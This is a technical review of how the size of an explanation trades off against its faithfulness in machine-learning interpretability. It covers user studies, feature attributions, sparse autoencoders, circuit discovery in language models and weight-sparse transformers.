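An investigator who receives ten explanatory subgraphs for one prediction has to read them all and work out how they differ. The amount of reading depends on the size of each explanation and the number of explanations, $k$. Both also affect how hard the explanations are to compare, as does how much they overlap.

### Many small explanations can mean more reading

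Suppose that a graph has 100 edges, and that one method returns a single subgraph of 30 edges while another returns ten subgraphs of 8 edges each. The second method has the better conciseness score, 0.92 against 0.70, because conciseness measures one subgraph at a time. But it gives the reader 80 edges to go through instead of 30. Some other invented combinations show the same pattern:

| Explanations returned | Edges in each | Edges to read | Pairs to compare |
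|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 45 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 300 |

The last column is $k(k-1)/2$. A reader can avoid most of these comparisons by keeping a favourite and checking each new explanation against it, which takes nine comparisons for ten explanations. But this only works if the reader already knows what to look for, and people often ask for several trade-offs because they haven't decided yet.

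Overlap between subgraphs can greatly reduce how much a person has to read. If the ten subgraphs share the same 6 edges and each has 2 of its own, they contain 6 + 10 × 2 = 26 different edges. A display that draws the shared part once and highlights the differences would then show fewer edges than the single large subgraph. Methods that reward diversity, such as DSX, favor sets with less overlap, which leave more to read.

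### Two experiments with rules about aliens

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured how quickly and accurately people could use explanations of different sizes. The researchers recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. Each question gave some observations about an alien, a recommended meal, and a set of rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. One rule might be that the alien wants vegetables or grains on rainy weekends. Participants decided whether the recommendation fit the rules. Another version used medicines instead of meals. The researchers chose aliens because nobody knows anything about their diets or diseases, so participants had to rely on the explanation.

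The researchers wrote the rules themselves and varied them in three ways, each in a separate experiment:

- Length: the explanation had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and each rule's outcome had up to 2 or 5 terms.
- New concepts: the explanation used between one and five of these. A new concept is a combination of conditions that other rules rely on, such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing".
- Repetition: the same condition appeared in between one and five places.

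Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran a larger version of the experiment, recruiting 900 people and keeping 367. They added a simulation task, in which participants chose a suitable recommendation themselves, and a counterfactual task, in which participants judged whether changing one observation would change the alien's satisfaction with a given recommendation. Nearly the same researchers ran both experiments, so the second is not an independent replication.

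### What slowed people down

The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, counting only correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in the outcomes | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
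| Concepts written out in full, not named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

New concepts slowed people most. Repetition had a small effect, and only one of its four estimates was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Lage and colleagues note that developers of rule-based methods have worked to reduce the overlap between rules, and suggest focusing more on length and new concepts.

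The comparison between concepts and lines isn't quite fair, however, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines whose conditions did not apply. The results may reflect the number of necessary steps more than the difficulty of new ideas. If so, the effort a longer explanation takes depends on how much of it the reader has to use. Someone looking for the main reason in a list of ten attributions can stop after the first, but checking that the contributions add up to the output requires all ten.

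An extra line took about three times as long in the first experiment as in the second, and the reason is also unclear. In the second, each condition appeared three times however long the explanation was, so the longer explanations may have contained more lines that participants could skip. Lage and colleagues' text describes the effect of length as significant only for meals, but their table shows significant effects only for medicines.

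The task affected response time at least as much as the explanation's length did. In the 2019 length experiment, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions. At the estimated rate, an explanation would need 14 to 18 more lines to add that much time. An explanation short enough for one task can therefore be slow to use for another.

### What reduced accuracy

Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the variations had little effect on accuracy, but length seems to have reduced it substantially in their results. The estimated change per extra line is −0.012 for meals and −0.017 for medicines. They describe these numbers as results of a logistic regression, which would make them tiny changes in the log-odds of a correct answer. But changes that small could not be statistically significant with the 876 answers they had for medicines, so the numbers are almost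 certainly changes in the probability itself. Going from 2 lines to 10 would then lower accuracy by about 9 percentage points for meals and 14 for medicines. Only the effect for medicines is significant after correction for the number of tests.

By contrast, each new concept raised accuracy by about 4 points for medicines, even though it also slowed people down. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more carefully.

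Neither effect appeared again in 2019, when Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of length, concepts or repetition on accuracy. But they had excluded 59% of their recruits, compared with 25% in 2018, almost all for mistakes on the practice questions. The people who would have struggled most with long explanations may have been missing from the results. The task did affect accuracy. The estimates imply that someone who got 95% of the simulation questions right would get about 80% of the counterfactual ones right in the length experiment, and between 87% and 93% in the other two.

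Both teams told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so difficulty mostly increased the time they took. In pilot studies for the second experiment, a time limit made people much less accurate. A loan officer with two minutes per case might therefore make mistakes with an explanation that only slowed these participants down.

Lage and colleagues also describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) with a more realistic task, predicting house prices. There, longer explanations made it harder for people to work out the model's prediction accurately, which fits the 2018 result better than the 2019 one.

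### Is seven the limit?

Researchers often justify short explanations by citing the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. For example, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), who developed a method for computing short feature attributions, cite Miller's limit and a stricter one of four or five for variables that interact. They also cite both alien experiments as evidence that explanations need to be concise.

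Shorter explanations were faster to use, which supports conciseness in general, but the experiments provide no evidence for a limit of seven items. Participants could see the rules the whole time, so they didn't have to remember them. Every question in the 2019 experiment required three observations about the alien, however many lines the explanation had. The longest explanations had ten lines with up to five terms in each outcome, far more than seven items, but accuracy did not drop sharply.

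The experiments also could not have located a limit at seven. They tested lengths of 2, 5 and 10 lines or 2, 6 and 10 lines. The researchers then fitted linear trends to the results, which assumes that each additional line has the same effect. Finding a threshold would require testing every length from about four to ten and checking whether performance drops suddenly.

Even in Miller's account, one item can contain several features or edges, because people group information into familiar units, such as the digits of a well-known year. An investigator who recognises a peel chain might remember its twelve transactions as one pattern, while someone who doesn't recognise it sees twelve separate edges. A memory limit could still matter when people have to combine several contributions in their heads, or compare an explanation on the screen with one they saw earlier. Neither experiment tested such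 comparisons, because participants saw only one explanation at a time.

### What a short explanation leaves out

In these experiments, a two-line explanation was as faithful as a ten-line one, because the rules fully described the imaginary alien and left out nothing that could mislead people. Real methods usually shorten an explanation by leaving out something the model uses.

Koriche and colleagues illustrate this with an invented loan application. A rule that guarantees approval might need six conditions, covering income, debt, employment, citizenship and the ages of the account and the credit history. A shorter rule requires only an income of at least 65,000 and debts of at most 30% of income, but 2% of applicants who meet both conditions are still refused. The short rule is useful if the reader knows about the 2%, but a reader who takes it as a guarantee will be wrong about those applicants.

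Lage and colleagues mention two earlier user studies that bear on this risk. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found that people needed complete explanations to form an accurate idea of how a recommendation system worked. But Bussone and colleagues (2015) found that very detailed explanations from a medical decision-support system made people trust it more and rely on it too much, while short or missing explanations reduced both trust and over-reliance. So a long explanation can also mislead people, by making a system look more dependable than it is.

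### Limits, penalties and effective complexity

One can fix a level of faithfulness and find the smallest explanation that achieves it, instead of controlling size with a hard limit or a penalty. The size of that explanation is the effective complexity.

Take the earlier model $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, whose gradient is (3, 2, 1), and a second model whose gradient is (2, 2, 2). Their gradient-matching losses are as follows:

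| Features kept | Loss, gradient (3, 2, 1) | Loss, gradient (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

If explanations are limited to two features, both are equally short, but the second is much less faithful. If the loss must instead be at most 1, the effective complexity is 2 for the first model and 3 for the second, so both explanations meet the requirement but differ in length.

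Penalizing each feature guarantees neither the length of an explanation nor its faithfulness. With a penalty of 3 per feature, the best explanations have two and three features. With a penalty of 4.5, they have one and none. The second explanation goes from all three features to none because each feature lowers the loss by exactly 4, so a penalty below 4 keeps them all and a penalty above 4 removes them all.

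Effective complexity uses the threshold method to find the smallest explanation that meets a required level of faithfulness. It suits cases where an unfaithful explanation would be worse than a long one. The result depends on the level required, so a claim that a prediction "needs three features" means little unless that level is stated. Effective complexity can also be very hard to compute. Koriche and colleagues cite proofs that, for neural networks and decision trees, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result much better than returning every feature in the worst case (assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe).

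A hard limit on explanation size also makes the best explanation difficult to find, but approximate methods can do well in practice. Koriche and colleagues used an exact solver to find the best attribution with five coefficients. Within two minutes per explanation, the solver proved its answers optimal on every dataset with up to 69 features, but in only 2 of 60 cases with 149 features or more. Their approximate method, iterative hard thresholding (IHT), repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error and then keeps only five of them. It took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation, and its average errors were at most 6% higher than the solver's.

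### Faithfulness with five features

In the same study, Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 16 datasets, chose ten inputs from each, and set a budget of five non-zero coefficients per explanation. IHT, the exact solver and LIME used all five in each of the 160 cases. MAPLE, another method for explaining single predictions, has no setting that limits the number of coefficients. Its explanations ranged from a single coefficient on a dataset of medical charges to an average of 598 on a dataset about responses to cancer drugs. On the cancer dataset, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so a user could not predict how long the next explanation would be.

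The table shows the fidelity error on four of the datasets. This error is the squared difference between the attribution's output and the model's, averaged over altered copies of the input, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Features | IHT (5 coefficients) | LIME (5 coefficients) | MAPLE (no limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical charges | 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| Adult (income) | 42 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.269 |
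| Musk (molecules) | 644 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.095 |
| Cancer drugs | 1,652 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

On the cancer dataset, MAPLE used hundreds of coefficients, but its error was only 0.001 lower than LIME's with five. On the medical dataset, MAPLE used only one coefficient, which was too few. MAPLE ran with its default settings and was not designed to meet a size limit, so the comparison shows what happens when explanation size is uncontrolled. It doesn't show how well MAPLE could do with five features.

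The researchers also tested a version of the exact solver that limits the L1 norm (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values) to 5 instead of limiting the number of coefficients. On the cancer dataset, it used 1,413 coefficients on average, so their absolute values averaged at most about 0.004. A tighter limit would have removed some of them, but a user can't tell from the L1 norm alone how many features there are to read.

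LIME had a lower average fidelity error than the exact solver on 13 of the 16 datasets. It could do this because Koriche and colleagues require their own attributions to be anchored, meaning the contributions must add up to the model's output for that input. In their example, a low debt ratio contributes −3 points to a loan's interest rate and a short credit history contributes +11, which add up to the rate of 8%. LIME has no such requirement, and its contributions did not add up in any of the 160 cases.

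In 7 of the 80 classification cases, LIME's total was more than 1.0 away from the model's output. Koriche and colleagues code the classes as −1 and +1, so this is more than half the distance between them, not more than the full distance, as they describe it. The error is still serious, because a total that is off by more than 1 toward the other class indicates the wrong class. A reader would then see five reasons for the opposite of what the model predicted.

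The order also changes under their second measure, relevance error. It measures how far the model's outputs differ from its original output on altered inputs that have the same attribution total as the original input. LIME did worse than the exact solver on 15 datasets and tied on the remaining one. This measure favours anchored attributions, and Koriche and colleagues designed their methods with it in mind. But the result shows that fixing the size doesn't settle which explanation is best, because two measures of faithfulness can still rank explanations differently.

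They varied the budget from one to eight coefficients on four datasets. The relevance error of their own methods fell with every increase, so the results were no basis for stopping at five or seven.

### Longer and less faithful

But a longer explanation isn't always more faithful. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* tested decision trees as surrogates for classifiers that can give an input several labels at once. It measured faithfulness by AUC, the probability that the surrogate scores a random input with the label higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On a dataset of emotions in music, the trees reached 0.86 with about three features per label but only 0.76 with about 20. On a dataset of yeast genes, they reached 0.83 with about six features and 0.74 with about 50. The larger trees had learned accidental patterns in the training data. The small trees dominated them,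 so there was no trade-off between size and faithfulness. No tree of any size would have satisfied a user who required an AUC of 0.9.

The paper's own method, FLEX, became more faithful with every additional feature, and it matched or beat the trees on most datasets from about 20 features per label. But FLEX was fitted and tested on the same data, while the trees were tested on new data, so these results do not show that FLEX is better. They do imply that the choice of budget matters for FLEX, since every feature left out lowers its faithfulness, although the paper calls that choice "inconsequential".

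People also have to read more entries than the number of features per label. With 20 features per label, a complete explanation has 120 entries for the six emotion labels and 1,060 for an email dataset with 53 labels. Yeast genes have 4.24 labels on average, so explaining one gene's labels takes about 85 entries.

### What the counts miss

The number of features depends on how the data was prepared. Koriche and colleagues divided each numerical quantity, such as income, into four ranges and treated each range as a yes-or-no feature, so five coefficients could describe five quantities or only two.

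A small explanation is useful only if people understand the features it names. In the music dataset, the most important feature for the label "quiet" was Std_Acc_Mn_MFCC_1, which describes how much one property of the sound spectrum varies between segments of a recording. An explanation that names only this feature has the smallest possible size. An audio engineer might learn something from it, but most people would learn nothing.

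The alien experiments also show that a shorter text can take longer to use. If two rules both depend on the same four conditions, writing them out in full takes eight conditions. Defining a name for the four and using it in both rules reduces the total to seven terms: four conditions, the name in the definition and the name in each rule. Yet participants were 8 to 15 seconds slower when the explanation used named concepts. They had to look up the definition, because they couldn't guess from a name like "windy" that an alien was coughing or checking the news. Familiar names may work better. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Schmid and colleagues (2016) in which recognisable concepts sometimes made people faster.

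In their pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that layout also changed people's speed or accuracy, although the content stayed the same. Colour, position on the screen, using paragraphs instead of rules, and putting conclusions before conditions all had an effect. The main experiments used the layout that worked best, so the same rules in a worse layout would probably have taken longer. The times per line also can't be converted into times per edge, because rules in a list are easier to skip than edges in a drawing, and ten edges may be obvious at a glance if they form a chain but not if they cross each other.

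Readers also differ in how much they want to read. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant may have little time and needs every listed factor to be correct. The scientist may be willing to spend much longer on an explanation and can use expert knowledge to discard false leads, but might never find an interaction that a shorter explanation left out.

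## Faithfulness against size inside language models

To explain what happens inside a language model, researchers must first find units that people can understand. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In each layer, it represents every token by an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The individual numbers, called neurons, rarely have a clear meaning, because most respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore rewrite the activations as more readable features, or look for the few components that produce a particular behaviour. With either method, a larger explanation usually reproduces the model better.

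### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The basic version computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

The vector $h$ has one entry for every feature in the dictionary, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero, so most features are inactive. The vector $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. The size of the explanation is $L_0$, the average number of non-zero entries in $h$ per token. The reconstruction error, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, measures how unfaithful it is. Training minimises a weighted sum,

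$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1,$$

and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a larger error. Newer designs such as TopK set a hard limit instead and keep only the $K$ largest entries. Training SAEs with several values of $\lambda$ or $K$ and plotting error against $L_0$ gives the sparsity-fidelity front.

A second measure of fidelity puts $\hat{x}$ back into the model in place of $x$ and checks how well the model still predicts text. Loss recovered is

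$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.1 and 8.0, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. That sounds better than it is, because setting an activation to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it.

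### What the front predicts

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with a better front are also more useful. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small open models, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features and $L_0$ from 20 to 1,000. They scored each SAE on eight measures. One, sparse probing, tests whether a few features are enough to detect a concept such as a person's profession. Another, RAVEL, tests whether changing some features can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

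The front did not reliably predict the other scores. The Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific features together, ranked fifth of seven on the front with fewer than 100 active features, but it did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of $L_0$. No single $L_0$ was best, either. Having fewer active features often made the features easier to interpret, while having more improved reconstruction and RAVEL scores. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an $L_0$ of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

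Part of this evidence has since weakened. Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of the measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He built artificial activations from 16,384 known features so he could check how well an SAE had recovered them. Spurious Correlation Removal, which tests whether deleting a few features removes a bias from a classifier, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation, a related measure, barely correlated with true quality at its standard setting. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as training continued, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one.

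These are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka won. The other three are sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption (described below). Sparse probing did track true quality in the audit, and RAVEL's main score was highly repeatable, but Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features and did not audit absorption. The front therefore still seems to be an incomplete guide, though the evidence for this is weaker. None of the alternatives separated SAEs as clearly as reconstruction error did. When SAEs differed in only one setting, the measures' rankings of them were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08.

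A better trade-off between faithfulness and size can also improve results on other measures. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that briefly fine-tuning ReLU-based SAEs to preserve the model's predictions raised their sparse probing and RAVEL scores at about the same $L_0$. But *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that preserving more of the information in the activations did not concentrate concepts into one, two or five features.

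### Few active features, but many to learn

Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme example of what the front doesn't measure. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with only one active feature per token, so no SAE could beat it on sparsity or reconstruction error. But it would be a lookup table, and its features would not show what different activations have in common.

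Real dictionaries have a milder version of this problem, called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "mammal" and one for "pig". A text about pigs activates both. If the SAE instead learns a "pig" feature that includes the mammal information and a "mammal except pig" feature, the same text activates only one. The reconstruction is just as good and $L_0$ is lower, so training favours the second dictionary. But a person who reads the "mammal except pig" feature as "mammal" will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent pigs as mammals.

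Larger dictionaries also tend to split a concept into narrower features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No feature they found was active on all twelve, although many promoted the word in particular contexts. In SAEBench, larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and the interpretability of single features, but worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A user who compares only $L_0$ and error would choose the largest dictionary.

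Even a single active feature can be hard to label. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. Ameisen and colleagues could check some labels exactly by running every two-digit addition. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Such mistakes are probably more common for vaguer concepts, where no complete list of inputs exists. The dictionary also depends on chance. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features reappear when the same SAE is retrained from a different random start.

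### Circuits and their faithfulness curves

A circuit is a part of the model's computation that reproduces one behaviour. Its nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and its edges are the connections between them. GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 such edges.

The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers run the model on this prompt but give every component outside the circuit the value it would have on a counterfactual prompt, for example one with the names swapped. Let $m$ be the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, define the faithfulness of circuit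 $C$ in model $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. If the full model has a preference of +3, the empty circuit −3 and the circuit +2.1, its faithfulness is 5.1/6 = 0.85. On this scale, 0.5 means that the circuit has no preference between the names, so a half-faithful circuit has not half solved the task.

The score depends on these choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes to how components are replaced often alter it significantly. It also depends on how many edges the circuit may have, so Mueller and colleagues compare methods by their faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They then reduce the curve to one of two numbers:

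- The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and a circuit that outperforms the model because it leaves out unhelpful components gets extra credit.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and the same circuit is penalised for differing from the model.

The table shows CMD for indirect object identification.

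| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replace each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimate all effects from one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Estimate them from several gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| One gradient, whole nodes only | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Choosing whole nodes does badly because choosing a node includes all its outgoing edges. On Qwen, measuring each edge's effect exactly did much worse than estimating it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this happened because they used too few examples for this slow method, and because the effects of single edges don't predict the effect of removing many together.

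However, the areas barely reflect how faithful circuits are when they are small enough to read. The size axis is linear, so 90% of it covers circuits with more than a tenth of the edges, or over 3,200 edges in GPT-2 Small. Suppose one method is fully faithful with 0.1% of the edges, and another has zero faithfulness up to 1% and full faithfulness from 2%. The first needs about 32 edges and the second about 650, but their CMD scores would be 0 and 0.014. The curve itself is more useful than its area to someone who wants to inspect the circuit.

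MIB also found that SAE features were no better than neurons for locating a specific concept, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. In Gemma-2 2B, selected neurons passed 82% of the tests for the answer on average across layers, and selected SAE features passed 70%.

### Curves that cross

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found a case where the required faithfulness determines which of two models has the smaller circuit. He trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same billion tokens, one normally and the other adversarially, with small, deliberately harmful changes to the model's inputs. Both still chose the right name in over 99% of prompts. An SAE reconstructed the adversarially trained copy's activations more accurately, and 26% fewer features were active on the task, which might suggest that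 its circuit would be smaller too.

| Faithfulness required | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Below 80% faithfulness, the ordinary model needs fewer edges, but from 90% it needs many more. The area under the curve favours the ordinary model, at 0.87 against 0.60, so this score alone would hide its disadvantage at high faithfulness. A fixed threshold can also hide it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness, which would show no difference between Elimadi's models.

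The exact ratios are uncertain because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes. At 90%, the ordinary model needs between 2,000 and 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model between 512 and 1,000, so the ratio could be from 2 to 8. The pattern recurred at other strengths of adversarial training and on a second collection of text. But the evidence comes from one small model and mainly one task, and a circuit of 1,000 edges is still too large for a person to read.

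Researchers often report circuit size as a share of the model, which can make large circuits sound small. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept 29–32% of the edges in a model with 70 million parameters but about 3% in one with 1.4 billion. The smaller model has about 3,600 edges and the larger about 230,000, counted in the same way as for GPT-2 Small, so the number of edges left to read rises from about 1,100 to roughly 6,500. The larger model's circuits also differed more from the full model in their output probabilities.

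A point on the front can also represent more than one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the case where two circuits with little overlap are both faithful within the same tolerance. In that case, a method that returns only one circuit may give the false impression that the model has a single mechanism for the task.

### Pruning attribution graphs

Anthropic's circuit-tracing method builds circuits from learned features and explains one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Each feature can contribute to all later layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. On average, 235 features are active per token.

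For a given prompt, the attribution graph shows how the active features influence each other and the output. It also contains error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With these corrections the graph's output matches the model's exactly, so agreement on the output can't measure faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the influence comes from features rather than errors:

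- The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error.

On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ so much because errors accumulate along a path. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If 80% of the influence survives each step, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps, and if 78% survives each step, about 40% remains after 3.7. This rough calculation comes close to the reported scores.

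With 235 active features per token, a prompt of 20 tokens has about 4,700 feature nodes, far too many to read. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output and counts the removed nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give these results for a prompt about an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness | Completeness lost per node removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|
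| 236 | 0.87 | |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 | 0.0016 |
| 27 | 0.58 | 0.0043 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowers the score by only 0.04, whereas removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12. The default is a reasonable compromise for this prompt, but many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the most interesting paths. Most people will read this diagram, but it has no faithfulness score. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams for sufficiency, because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" parts.

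The graph has other gaps even before pruning. The method holds attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed a feature active on option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The scores don't reflect this omission. The graph may also describe a different mechanism from the model's. When the researchers changed a feature, the effects in the model and its replacement were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

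More recent transcoders score higher, although on different models and prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share a total of 360 active features per token instead of giving each layer a fixed number. With the same total, sharing raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902.

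The names of the scores can mislead here. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classifies the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, meaning how well the transcoder imitates the MLP blocks. It reserves "replacement" for how well the whole substitute model matches the original without corrections. Circuit Tracing's largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model did much worse on that stricter test, as the substitute chose the same next token on only half the prompts. (The researchers had excluded easy prompts.)

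The pruning method matters most when the graph has to be small. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) treats up to 200 features as readable and finds that the better pruning methods perform about equally well with 400 or more. A comparison made mostly on large circuits would therefore miss most of the difference between these methods. The limit of 200 is generous, given how much a few extra lines slowed people down in the experiments with rules about aliens.

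### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model to have smaller circuits, rather than look for a smaller explanation of an existing model. Because this changes the model, the trade-off is between the size of its circuits and its capability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has few connections.

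They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a required level of performance when each part of the model outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation. At every level of performance, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

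The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A second circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, averages a signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model output the wrong closing bracket. The model made that mistake, so the explanation passed a more direct test than most explanations in this field have passed. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

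Edge counts for these circuits can't be compared with those for circuits in GPT-2, because an edge here is a single weight, while an edge between two components of GPT-2 Small carries a vector of 768 numbers. The circuits also took time to understand despite their small size. The researchers spent about a day on each of three, which they had chosen because they looked simple. They describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. Their summary score, the geometric mean over the tasks, also gives large circuits less weight than an ordinary average would. Circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary average of 505.

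Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding parameters while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both, so larger models have a better Pareto front. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists both problems as unsolved. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) made progress on reading existing sparse models, finding that a substantial fraction of their non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

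A sparse model can serve only as a surrogate for the models people actually use. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change through the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. Both tests used a four-layer model and a hand-picked feature, so it is unclear whether the sparse circuit would faithfully explain a larger model.

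## Choosing one explanation from the Pareto set

Dominance can shorten a list of explanations, but it can't rank the ones that are left. Suppose explanations A, B and C have faithfulness and conciseness scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). None dominates another, so to choose among them we need to know how much faithfulness to give up for a gain in conciseness. That has to come from the task, the person who will use the explanation, or a convention such as picking the most balanced candidate.

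People can state their preferences before the search, during it or after seeing the results. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a survey of ways to support such decisions, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) cite research suggesting that people often form their preferences only when they face a choice. That is a reason not to ask for weights in advance. But the survey also notes that a search with five objectives can return hundreds of solutions, and most users want only one or a few.

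### Do different tasks need different qualities?

A task can guide the choice if it clearly needs one quality more than another. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, tested this with three tasks: checking whether a model used a forbidden feature, judging whether its output would fall after a change to the input, and predicting its output. The researchers made four kinds of feature attribution. One was as faithful as possible. The other three were as faithful as they could be while also being short, robust (the same for every input), or both.

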